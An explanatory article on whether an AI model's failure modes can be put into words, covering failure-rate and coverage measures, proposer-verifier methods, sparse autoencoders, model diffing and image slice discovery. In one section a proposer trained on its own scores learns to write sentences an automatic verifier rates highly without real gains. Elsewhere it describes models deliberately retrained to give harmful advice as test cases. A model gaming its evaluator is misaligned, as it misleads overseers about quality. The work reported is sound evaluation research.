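# Can a Model's Failure Modes Be Described in Human Language?

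## What it means to describe a failure mode

A failure mode of an AI model is a repeatable way in which the model goes wrong, as opposed to a single error. For example, an engineer might review the stop signs that a self-driving car's software missed and report that the software fails in snow, which describes a failure mode in ordinary language. People who build, test and regulate AI systems rely heavily on such descriptions because someone who has never seen the model's code can still act on them.

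*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) uses the stop-sign case to show how such a sentence can affect a company's decisions. The company might send cars to take more photographs in snowy regions, or delay its launch there. If the detector does as well in snow as anywhere else, the company has wasted its money, and retraining on the extra snow photographs may even make the detector worse on other pictures.

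A description of a failure mode can be plausible and easy to understand but false for a particular system. "It fails in snow" is an example. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) tested two detectors in conditions that included snow, rain, haze, blur and a dirty lens. Severe conditions reduced their recall, the share of real signs they found, by 68% on average. But the system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. Its developers attribute this to slower driving in snow, which gives the software more frames of each sign. The type of road mattered more than the weather. The system missed 1.16% of signs on highways, so a true description of its failures would mention highways instead of snow.

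### Behavior, inputs and cause

A sentence about a failure can describe what the model does wrong, on which inputs, or why. An engineer who says that a traffic sign detector "fails in snow" is describing the inputs. The reader can infer the behavior (the detector misses a sign that is there) but not the cause. Snow might hide the red face of the sign, or the training photographs might include very few winter scenes.

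A clear description of what a system does wrong, and in which situations, may not settle why it fails or whether a repair has worked, even long afterward. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes both the behavior and the inputs. In certain circumstances, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had already updated the software. Eleven months later, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator opened a new inquiry, partly to determine the causes, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was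 complete.

What follows is mainly about the inputs on which a model fails. Anyone with enough labeled examples can test a claim about inputs by counting, and an overseer deciding when to distrust a model needs that claim more urgently than a theory of the cause. But it is weaker knowledge than a theory of the cause, because an attribute can accompany errors without causing them. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) built a tool that finds visual attributes associated with errors, and they leave human experts to judge whether an attribute has any causal connection to the right answer. Suppose most of the snowy photographs come from unlit country roads and darkness causes the errors. "Snow" will then predict the errors in those photographs quite well, but it will be a poor predictor in a snowy, well-lit city.

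### Failure rate, coverage and performance gap

The *failure region* is the set of inputs on which a model errs much more often than it does overall. A *description* is a sentence that a person, or a model standing in for one, can use to judge whether a new input belongs to that region. The model's behavior determines the region, so a description can be wrong, either by including inputs outside the region or by missing inputs inside it.

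Three numbers show how good the attempt is. Write T for all the test inputs, E for the ones on which the model errs, M for the ones that match the description, and |M| for the number of inputs in M. Then:

- failure rate = |E ∩ M| / |M|, the share of matching inputs on which the model errs
- coverage = |E ∩ M| / |E|, the share of all the model's errors that fall under the description
- performance gap = (accuracy on T) − (accuracy on M), which equals the failure rate minus the overall error rate |E| / |T|

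Singla and colleagues define the same first two quantities but call them "error rate" and "error coverage". The performance gap measure comes from Johnson and colleagues.

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 photographs, each with a stop sign, and the detector misses 100 of the signs. Snow appears in 50 of the photographs, and the detector misses the sign in 30 of those. The engineer then tries a longer description, "it is snowing and snow hides the upper part of the sign", which fits 20 photographs, and the detector misses the sign in 18 of them. *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (2023) found that snow-like patches over the upper part of a stop sign defeated a common object detector, while the same amount of snow over the lower part did not.

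| Description | Images matched | Errors among them | Failure rate | Coverage | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any photograph" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 0 points |
| "Snow" | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% | 50 points |
| "Snow hides the upper part of the sign" | 20 | 18 | 90% | 18% | 80 points |
| A list of the 100 wrong images | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 90 points |

"Snow" is a good description here, but it does not account for 70 of the 100 errors, which happened in the other 950 photographs. It also does not mean that the detector always fails in snow. The detector found 20 of the 50 snowy signs, and one more success in snow would not prove the engineer wrong.

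The longer sentence is more reliable and catches less. The 12 errors that it gives up are in the remaining 30 snowy photographs, where the detector misses 40% of the signs, four times its overall rate. So those photographs arguably belong to the failure region too, and the more precise description has cut them off. Some loss of this sort is hard to avoid, because the measures constrain each other:

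coverage = failure rate × (share of inputs matched) / (overall error rate)

If a model errs on 10% of the photographs, a description that fits 2% of them can cover at most a fifth of the errors, even if the model fails on every photograph it fits. The choice between "snow" and the longer sentence depends on the job. Somebody deciding where to launch the cars probably wants the wider coverage of "snow", while somebody hunting for a bug may do better with the longer sentence, where the model missed 18 out of 20.

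Researchers also choose how badly a model must perform on a group before the group counts as a failure mode. Johnson and colleagues called a description correct if the gap was above 20 points. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), a study of how to warn users about the mistakes of large language models (LLMs), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues set the threshold at one wrong answer in three, and noted that in medical diagnosis even one in four may deserve a warning. Both thresholds are far too high for very accurate models. The traffic-sign system missed 1.16% of signs on highways, about twice its clear-weather rate, but the difference is less than one percentage point.

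Outside the laboratory, people often have a description of a failure mode but not its failure rate or the description's coverage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, which relies on cameras alone. In poor visibility, "such as glare and airborne obscurants", the software did not detect that its cameras had lost performance, or warned the driver too late. The regulator had identified nine incidents. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the drives through glare that ended safely, which the investigation summary does not include. Coverage can't be calculated either, because limits in Tesla's own data and labeling prevented a uniform search for crashes, so the regulator suspects that some went unreported.

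### Limits that a useful description must meet

People can always describe a model's known failures by listing them. The engineer could number the thousand photographs and write down the numbers of the 100 that the model got wrong. As the last row of the table shows, this list has a perfect failure rate and perfect coverage, but it can't be used to predict whether the model will fail on a new photograph. Whether a model's failures can be described is therefore an interesting question only if the description must be short enough to use, possible for people to apply, and true of new data.

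Singla and colleagues want descriptions to be short because psychology studies indicate that people can hold only a few chunks of information in mind at once. Their tool predicts errors with a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the input. They limit each tree to a depth of three tests, which produces rules such as "the weather is rainy and the light is low". A short description can still be too broad. "Complex problem solving", an example from Stringham and colleagues, would cover many of a language model's errors but also many of its correct answers. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose *EvalTree* produces lists of language-model weaknesses, ask that a description be neither too specific nor too generic, pick out low performance, and contribute to good coverage.

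Applying a description means deciding whether it fits a new input, and different people should mostly reach the same answer. Even "snow" can be unclear, for example when a photograph shows a clear road with white fields on either side. Johnson and colleagues had to write a labeling guide before they could decide which photographs matched a given description. Zeng and colleagues have a language model decide, which is much cheaper and is reasonable as long as people who read the same description would sort the inputs in roughly the same way. If people would sort them differently, the model's answers depend on something the description doesn't contain.

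Requiring a description to hold on new data guards mainly against luck. Three photographs picked at random from the thousand will all be errors about once in 1,000 tries. If a program tests 5,000 candidate descriptions that each fit three photographs, it should therefore find about five with a 100% failure rate, even if the errors have no pattern. Larger groups are safer but still leave doubt, since 18 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 70% to 97%. Because the engineer chose the description for its striking numbers, the true rate is more likely to be below 90% than above it. A *verifier*, a person or model that checks the description against examples nobody used to write it, can address this problem. Intuition is a poor substitute. In the user study by Johnson and colleagues, the number of images that fit a person's description did not predict whether the description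 was correct.

### Four ways in which description can fail

An engineer may search for weeks without finding a sentence that meets these limits, often because nobody has thought of the right one yet. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish concepts that a researcher has not identified from concepts that the researcher does not understand. For example, an analyst who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on. A better search can solve that problem, but four other obstacles are more fundamental.

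The errors may follow no pattern, in which case no property of a photograph, visible or otherwise, makes a miss more likely. Even if a description looked good on the old thousand photographs, the model will miss only about 10% of the photographs that fit it in the next thousand. Since there is no failure region, a sentence can describe only the individual errors.

People may also be able to see a pattern that their language has no name for. For example, the detector might miss signs in the kind of mottled light that bare branches cast when the sun is low. After seeing twenty such photographs, most people could probably sort new ones correctly but would still struggle to say what they were sorting by. They lack a word for the pattern, but somebody could coin one.

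A description can also be too long. Every condition may have an ordinary name, but the true description might combine a dozen of them, such as snow on the upper part, a distance of more than thirty meters, and a truck in the next lane. The errors may also be too varied for a few descriptions to cover. If the 100 misses fall into 50 groups of two, each with its own accurate sentence, then each sentence covers only 2% of the misses. Stringham and colleagues raise this possibility for language models, and observe that such error types would be too numerous for users to remember and too specific to apply widely. A computer could store all 50 sentences and check every input against them, but a person supervising the system could not.

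Finally, people may be unable to perceive the pattern. Singla and colleagues warn that a trained model can attend to very different visual attributes from those people focus on, and image classifiers can use features too faint for people to see. A pattern is *human-legible* if people can recognize it in new examples and name it briefly enough to be useful. It is *alien* if it predicts the model's behavior but people cannot recognize or name it, even after seeing examples. The mottled light is currently neither, but it becomes human-legible once it has a name that people can learn to apply.

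All four cases look the same to the engineer, who in each one looks for a sentence that describes the errors and finds none. To narrow down the possibilities, the engineer can train a second model to predict, from the photograph alone, whether the detector will miss the sign. If its predictions beat chance on new photographs, the errors follow some pattern, even if it is hard to put into words. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that there is no pattern, since a different predictor or more data might have succeeded.

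### Where automated methods look for patterns

Few people can read thousands of errors, so most current methods use software to propose the groups, and often the sentences describing them. These methods use numerical representations of the inputs, three of which recur throughout the research.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a neural network computes for a text or an image. Training gives similar inputs similar numbers, so each input can be treated as a point in space and the distance between any two can be measured. *Clustering* sorts these points into groups. In k-means, a standard method, the user chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centers among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Zeng and colleagues,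 for instance, have a language model write down the skill that each test question requires, embed those short texts, and split them repeatedly with k-means to form a tree of increasingly narrow skills. A *slice* is a subset of the data, found by an algorithm such as clustering, on which the model performs poorly. A slice is *coherent* if people can find one description that fits its members. Clustering doesn't guarantee coherence, and when the inputs are images it produces only groups of images, so someone still has to say what the images in each group have in common.

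An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes internally at one point while it processes an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, then produces words from them. Embeddings are also activations, typically taken from near the end of a network. Embeddings from a separate network give the engineer information about the photograph, while the detector's own activations show how the detector processed it. Those activations may separate the detector's hits from its misses even where the photographs look alike to a person, but a person cannot understand them in raw form.

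*Sparse autoencoders* are an attempt to make activations readable. Such an autoencoder is a small network that takes in an activation x, converts it into another list z, and rebuilds x from z as closely as it can. The list z can be much longer than x, but almost all of its entries must be zero for any given input. The idea behind this, as Peng and colleagues explain, is that a large body of text contains a huge number of concepts while a single sentence contains only a few. In one common version, training minimizes

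‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and a larger λ forces more of the entries to zero. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and with luck it is active only when one particular concept is present. Peng and colleagues list features for the Byzantine Empire and for symptoms of meningitis. The words come from a language model, which reads texts that activate the feature strongly alongside texts that do not, and proposes what the strong ones share. To use this on failures, a researcher looks for features that tend to be active when the model errs, and takes their labels as candidate descriptions. A label is only a guess about what the feature responds to, and the link to errors is a further guess, so a verifier has to check the resulting sentence like any other.

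Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because a single neuron, one number in the network's activations, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers now dispute how serious that problem is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that people can now understand most neurons directly.

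## Describing in words how two sets of texts differ

An engineer can search for a language model's failure modes by sorting its test questions into those it got wrong and those it got right, then looking for a sentence that is true more often of the questions in the first group. Comparing any two collections of texts, such as this year's tweets and last year's, involves the same problem, so a general method for describing such differences can also describe failures.

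Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used two language models to describe how two collections of texts differ. The *proposer*, GPT-3, reads about five texts from each collection, the most it could take in at once, and suggests sentences about how they differ. The *verifier* checks every suggestion against many more texts, because five texts can easily share a property by accident. Zeng and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for EvalTree.

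### From a few examples to a score

Call the failed inputs D₁ and the successful ones D₀. The system then works in four steps:

1. It trains a small classifier to guess which pile a text comes from, and favors the texts on which the classifier is most confident. The piles overlap, so a purely random handful might hide the difference.
2. It shows GPT-3 five texts from each pile and has it complete a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different texts produces 60 candidate descriptions.
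3. It draws random pairs, one text from each pile, and asks a question-answering model whether the D₁ text fits the candidate better than the D₀ text. It then repeats the question with the texts swapped, which cancels out any tendency to favor one position.
4. It scores each candidate on 400 such pairs and returns the best five.

The score is called *classification accuracy*. For a sentence s, it is the average over random pairs of

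h = ½ × [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

where x₁ comes from D₁, x₀ comes from D₀, and V is 1 if the verifier answers that the first text fits s better and 0 if it does not. A pair counts as 1 if the failed input fits better, as 0 if the successful one does, and as ½ if neither does. A useless sentence scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose "contains slang" is true of 70% of the failed inputs and 20% of the successful ones. In a random pair, the chance that only the failed input contains slang is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chance that only the successful one does is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The remaining 38% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the sentence's score is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. Adding half the difference between the two percentages to 0.5 gives the same score.

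The 70% is the description's coverage, but the failure rate also depends on how often the model errs. If it errs on 100 questions out of 1,000, slang appears in 70 of the errors and 180 of the correct answers, so the failure rate is 70 / 250, or 28%. The two descriptions from the stop-sign example, where the detector also erred on 100 inputs out of 1,000, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Description | Share of errors matched (coverage) | Share of successes matched | Classification accuracy | Failure rate |
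|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Contains slang" | 70% | 20% | 0.75 | 28% |
| "Snow" | 30% | 2.2% | 0.64 | 60% |
| "Snow hides the upper part of the sign" | 18% | 0.2% | 0.59 | 90% |

Ranking these descriptions by classification accuracy puts them in the opposite order from ranking them by failure rate. When errors are rare, classification accuracy favors broad descriptions that cover many errors, even if the model usually succeeds on the inputs they fit. Someone who wants to know when to distrust the model should also calculate the failure rate.

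### A benchmark with known answers

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 pairs of text collections for which people had already described the difference, for example "is against feminism" or "asks about a location". The researchers compared the system's five best sentences with the human description, without knowing which version of the system had written them. A smaller GPT-3 model with no extra training and no verifier came close to the human description for 7% of the pairs. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%. Training the proposer on about 300 examples raised it to 61%, and switching to the largest GPT-3 model raised it to 76%.

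These results are from 2022, and any current language model would make a much better proposer. The jump from 7% to 31% is probably of more lasting interest, because it came from adding a checking step to the same proposer. The checking was still rough. In 31 tasks, at least one of the best system's five sentences had mostly the same meaning as the human description, but the top-ranked sentence did in only 13, so a person still had to read the list and choose.

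Every task in the benchmark had a human-written answer, so the results show how often the system finds a difference that people can already describe, but not whether or how often texts differ in ways that nobody can describe. Even where the human answer was wrong, the right one was easy to put into words. One collection supposedly contrasted subjective with objective sentences, but the system described the objective ones as film plot summaries, which the raters marked as unrelated to the human description. The researchers then looked up how its creators had assembled the collection, and found that the "objective" sentences did come from plot summaries and the "subjective" ones from film reviews.

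In a smaller test with no existing answer, Zhong and colleagues clustered Wikipedia sentences by their embeddings. One of the researchers read 20 sentences from each of ten clusters and described what each set had in common. Crowdworkers then judged which texts fit the descriptions. The researcher's descriptions scored 0.77 on average, and the system's scored 0.80 after the same researcher had picked the best of its five suggestions for each cluster. But embeddings group sentences largely by meaning, so the clusters were likely to have something nameable in common, which may not be true of a model's errors.

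The method helped the researchers find one failure mode that they could test directly. They gave the system a standard collection of spam and ordinary text messages, and it found that the spam had more hyperlinks. They suspected that a classifier trained on this collection would treat links as proof of spam. The classifier was 99% accurate on messages like those in its training data, but when they gave it ten of their own work messages that contained links, it labeled all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it labeled all ten as ordinary messages. This is stronger evidence than a high score because removing only the links eliminated the errors.

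### Descriptions that serve a purpose

Two collections usually differ in many ways, and the most obvious difference may be of no interest. If a school compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about writing style, "achieves higher scores" is true but doesn't describe style. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore give the proposer a statement of what the user wants to learn, and judge the resulting descriptions separately on validity and relevance.

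Validity is the average certainty that the description fits a text from one collection, minus the same average for the other:

V(h) = mean of T(h, x) over collection A − mean of T(h, x) over collection B

T(h, x) is how certain three crowdworkers are, on average, that description h is true of text x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The validity of h is its average score on the first set of texts minus its average score on the second. If "contains slang" averaged 0.7 on the first set and 0.2 on the second, its validity would be 0.5. For yes-or-no properties, validity is classification accuracy rescaled so that a useless description scores 0 instead of 0.5. Relevance is a rating from 0 to 2 of how well the description serves the user's goal.

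To test the system, the researchers generated 300 problems in which the collections differed in two ways. For instance, all of one collection might be in English and all of the other in French, while most of the first was about sports and most of the second about art. The stated goal was to learn how the topics differed, so "is in English" was a wrong answer. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system gave the right answer 27% of the time. It scored 15% without the goal, 8% without the verifier, and 5% without either. These figures count only answers equivalent to the correct one, and the full system scored 53% when similar answers also counted. On real problems, the goal raised the share of fully relevant suggestions from 52% to 79%.

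The real problems included sets of inputs that one model got right and another got wrong. In one of them, the researchers compared two models trained on different datasets to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Among the examples that only one model got right, the system reported that an informal tone was more common in those one model got right than in those the other did. The automatic verifier scored the validity of this description at 0.24, but crowdworkers scored it at 0.08. So the difference was real but small, and knowing that a sentence is informal would help little in predicting which model gets it right.

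The verifier gave higher validity scores than people did to all five descriptions that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail. Part of the gap may be luck, because the system had picked these descriptions for their high automatic scores, while the crowdworkers judged texts from a separate half of the data that the system had never seen. But the verifier's judgments about which texts fit a description also differed from people's. In another experiment, the researchers trained a proposer on its own highest-scoring suggestions, and it mostly learned to write sentences that a language model would score highly. Its validity by its own estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while validity by human judgment rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

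Errors by a verifier can change a conclusion even when the verifier is right about most individual texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared statistical results based on language models' labels with those based on correct labels. The estimated effects differed by more than chance would explain in 35% to 42% of the hypotheses, depending on the model that did the labeling. Human checks avoid this problem but are expensive. The goal-driven system produced 3,296 descriptions, and the researchers paid about $1,500 to have people check 21 of them, chosen partly because they looked likely to pass. Thirteen passed a statistical procedure that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. This gives some confidence in those thirteen but doesn't show what share of the other descriptions are true.

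### What one model does that another does not

A developer about to replace one model with another often wants to know what will change. Researchers call the search for such changes *model diffing*. Here the two sets of texts are the models' answers to the same prompts, so the resulting sentences describe behavior instead of inputs.

One approach replaces the proposer with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run every answer through a separate "reader" model whose autoencoder has about 65,000 features, nearly all with a short label. They count how often each feature is active in each collection and take the features whose frequencies differ most as candidates. A language model then rewrites these features' labels as descriptions. The features are a ready-made list of possible differences, so no model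 has to find a pattern by reading a few examples.

Using this toolkit, Jiang and colleagues found that the chatbot Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the user's question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. On average, their method found larger differences than methods that used only language models, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. They also hid ten texts with an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method found the combinations, but a language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

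The toolkit also produced a description of the inputs that trigger an odd behavior. In the training data for Tulu-3, a language model based on Llama 3.1, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with a feature for hope in the answers. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 used the phrase when a problem had several parts and included a character, even in some programming questions. The standard chat version of Llama 3.1 never used it.

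The apparent advantage of autoencoders shrank when Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared them with a better language-model method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). This method has a language model list the differences between the two answers to each prompt. Software clusters the lists by their embeddings, and the language model summarizes each cluster in one sentence. The researchers ran both methods on answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and checked the descriptions on 500 other prompts.

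They also replaced the single score with two. A judge model reads a description and a pair of answers, then picks the answer that shows the described behavior more strongly, or neither. *Frequency* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks an answer. *Accuracy* is the share of those picks that match the model named in the description. Kempf and colleagues point out that a combined score can hide the difference between frequency and accuracy. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model gets the same combined score as one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time. Classification accuracy has the same weakness, and would be 0.55 in both cases.

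They compared three pairs of models. Two of the pairs each contained an original model and a version that researchers had deliberately trained to behave differently: a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair was the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of a newer version.

| Difference described | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
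|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: the retrained model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen: the retrained model gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen: the retrained model gives harmful or counterintuitive advice, often overconfidently | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemini: the preview uses tables to organize information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
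| Gemini: the preview uses more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |

The methods were about equally accurate overall, but the language-model method tended to describe behavior, while the autoencoder method often described characters and words. A simple count supported the finding about tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The perfect accuracy in the first row is based on only 17 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), and a true accuracy of about 80% could also produce 17 correct picks out of 17.

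Neither method discovered that the Gemma model assumed the user was a woman. The model showed this assumption when the researchers asked it questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts gave it much chance to. Even on those, fewer than 7% of its answers assumed a female user, about the same rate as the original model. Comparing outputs can only describe behavior that the chosen prompts bring out. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, and other researchers have tried to describe what training changed in a model's weights.

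Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, study which individual words a model predicts badly. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so the probability a model gives the actual next word measures how well it predicted that word. For about 80 million words of text, they combined an embedding of each word in its context with the probabilities from two models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the result, collected up to 50 words that most strongly activated each feature, and kept the features for which the two models' probabilities differed substantially. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described what the words in each feature's list had in common.

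The descriptions are very specific. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 was better than the original at predicting "were" after "if you", and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Of the 26 features that distinguished the two models, 17 favored the chat version, even though it was clearly worse at predicting text overall. An average score would not have shown those strengths. To see whether such differences also affect what models write, Tjuatja and Neubig made eight predictions about which of two models would use a particular word or symbol more often. Six were correct when tested on 500 texts from each model.

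In BehaviorBox, the researchers discarded any group of words in which neither they nor Claude could find a theme, however large the performance difference. When the autoencoder gave more weight to the two models' probabilities, the words in a group showed a more consistent performance difference but had less in common in meaning. Because the autoencoder had the models' performance among its inputs, it could form a group simply by collecting words on which one model did worse. A discarded group therefore need not reflect a pattern alien to humans and, like the list of 100 wrong images, might be no use for predicting new failures.

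Some methods show the user examples as well as descriptions. The toolbox in *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) can pick out a typical example and report that one dataset contains fewer like it, so the user can recognize a difference without having a name for it. Raw examples can also be better than a summary for noticing details. In experiments reported in *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people were better at spotting specific differences between two sets of model outputs when they read a plain list than when they used a graph that merged the outputs. The graph was better for judging which set was more varied.

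### The search always returns a sentence

A proposer that can only write sentences will return one even when no sentence can express how the two sets of texts differ. In the 2022 benchmark, one set consisted of questions that ask about an entity. The closest of the system's five descriptions was that each text "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'", which is specific and easy to check but has nothing to do with the actual difference. Autoencoder methods have a similar limitation, because they can only choose from the features that the autoencoder learned. Jiang and colleagues note that the company that released their autoencoder had removed many of the features related to harmful content, which are among those a safety researcher would most want.

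The evidence that a failure mode is describable is therefore the score of the best description, not the existence of a description. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate inflates that score. If a proposer suggests 60 unrelated sentences that each fit about half the texts in each pile, every sentence has a true score of 0.5, but the best will score about 0.54 on 400 random pairs by luck.

The sentence about informal tone had a validity of 0.08, which is also 0.54 on this scale. This is much better evidence than the lucky winner's 0.54 because the crowdworkers measured it on texts that weren't used to choose the sentence. If there were no real difference, a result that strong would occur only about twice in a thousand tries. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test to compare two models. A judge model is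 given one description and one new text, without being told which model wrote the text, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the description points to one of the models as the author. The researchers then calculate how often a text from that model gets a higher rating than a text from the other, which is the equivalent of classification accuracy for graded answers. They also correct for the number of descriptions they test.

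A low score is harder to interpret. The errors may have no pattern, or the verifier may be unable to apply a good description. In the spam example, the verifier was unreliable even at checking whether a message contained a hyperlink. The classifier from the first step of the 2022 method could serve as the second model that predicts errors, although Zhong and colleagues used it only to choose examples. If it picked out the failed input in 90% of new pairs while the best sentence scored 0.60, the sentence would capture only a small part of the pattern.

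## Describing the images on which a classifier fails

A language model can read a few texts that a classifier got wrong and suggest what they share, but misclassified photographs come without words, so a program has to supply them at some stage. Research on *slice discovery*, the search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly, has tried doing this in two orders. Domino and PlaneSpot group the errors first and leave the wording for later, which can produce a group that no short phrase fits. PRIME first attaches words to every image and then looks for combinations of words that go with errors. This avoids that problem, but it can find only the failures that its vocabulary can express.

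### Grouping the errors, then naming the groups

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example of the need for such a search. Some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital records may not note whether a drain is visible, so an engineer may not be able to sort the X-rays by whether they show a drain and count the errors in each group.

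Their method, Domino, works in three steps:

1. It embeds every image with a network trained on images and their captions. For ordinary photographs this network is CLIP, which gives an image and a text that fits it similar numbers, so that a program can compare pictures with phrases directly.
2. It clusters the embeddings, taking into account the correct label and the model's prediction for each image. A cluster therefore tends to collect pictures that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way.
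3. For each cluster with many errors, it averages the embeddings of the images, subtracts the average for the whole class, and returns the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds of points and gives each image a probability of belonging to each cloud. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write the quantity to maximize as

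Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

Here uᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its correct label, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, and Sⱼ is cloud j. The term P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) is large when image i resembles the other images in cloud j. The terms in brackets are large when those images also share its correct label and prediction, and γ sets how much weight these terms get.

Suppose the detector missed the stop sign in a photograph that lies between two clouds, one where it missed 90% of the signs and one where it missed 10%. All the photographs contain a sign, so only the predictions differ. With γ = 1, the miss multiplies the odds that the photograph joins the high-error cloud by nine. With Domino's default of γ = 10, it multiplies them by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Appearance still matters, because small differences across a hundred or more coordinates can add up to an equally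 large factor, but the default makes Domino strongly favor slices that consist mostly of errors.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They gave each case a known weak slice by making one kind of example rare in the training data, linking the label to an irrelevant attribute, or adding wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

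PlaneSpot, the method introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), uses activations from the last hidden layer of the classifier under study, whereas Domino uses a separate network. It compresses these activations to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third, and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which favors large groups over a few images misclassified by chance. PlaneSpot returns images without captions, so a person has to describe what the images in each cluster have in common.

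### How a coherent slice can mislead

A tool that selects for errors can make a group of images look like a failure mode even if the model usually classifies them correctly. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that correctly classifies 90% of the photographs of zebras with people. If the tool returns only the other 10%, a user will see only errors and may conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

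The stop-sign example shows why looking harder at the slice doesn't help. The detector misses 100 signs in 1,000 photographs, including 30 of the 50 in snow. Suppose that 200 of the photographs show a sign next to a tree, and that the detector misses 20 of those. A slice discovery tool returns two slices of 20 photographs:

| Description that fits the slice | Misses in the slice | All photographs that fit | Misses among them | Failure rate | Performance gap |
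|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow" | 20 of 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 50 points |
| "Next to a tree" | 20 of 20 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0 points |

Both slices are perfectly coherent and contain only errors. But the detector does no worse next to trees than anywhere else, and the tool left out the 180 photographs that would prove this. The engineer can tell the two descriptions apart only by looking for other photographs that match them.

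### Whether people arrive at true descriptions

Researchers had mostly judged slices by whether someone could say what the images had in common. Johnson and colleagues checked whether those descriptions were true. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, to recognize objects in everyday photographs, and used five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 slices.

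Fifteen students with some machine learning experience each examined 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the 20 top-ranked images, wrote one description of a group on which the model does badly, and marked the images that fit it. Three students saw each slice, and the study produced 180 descriptions, or hypotheses, in total.

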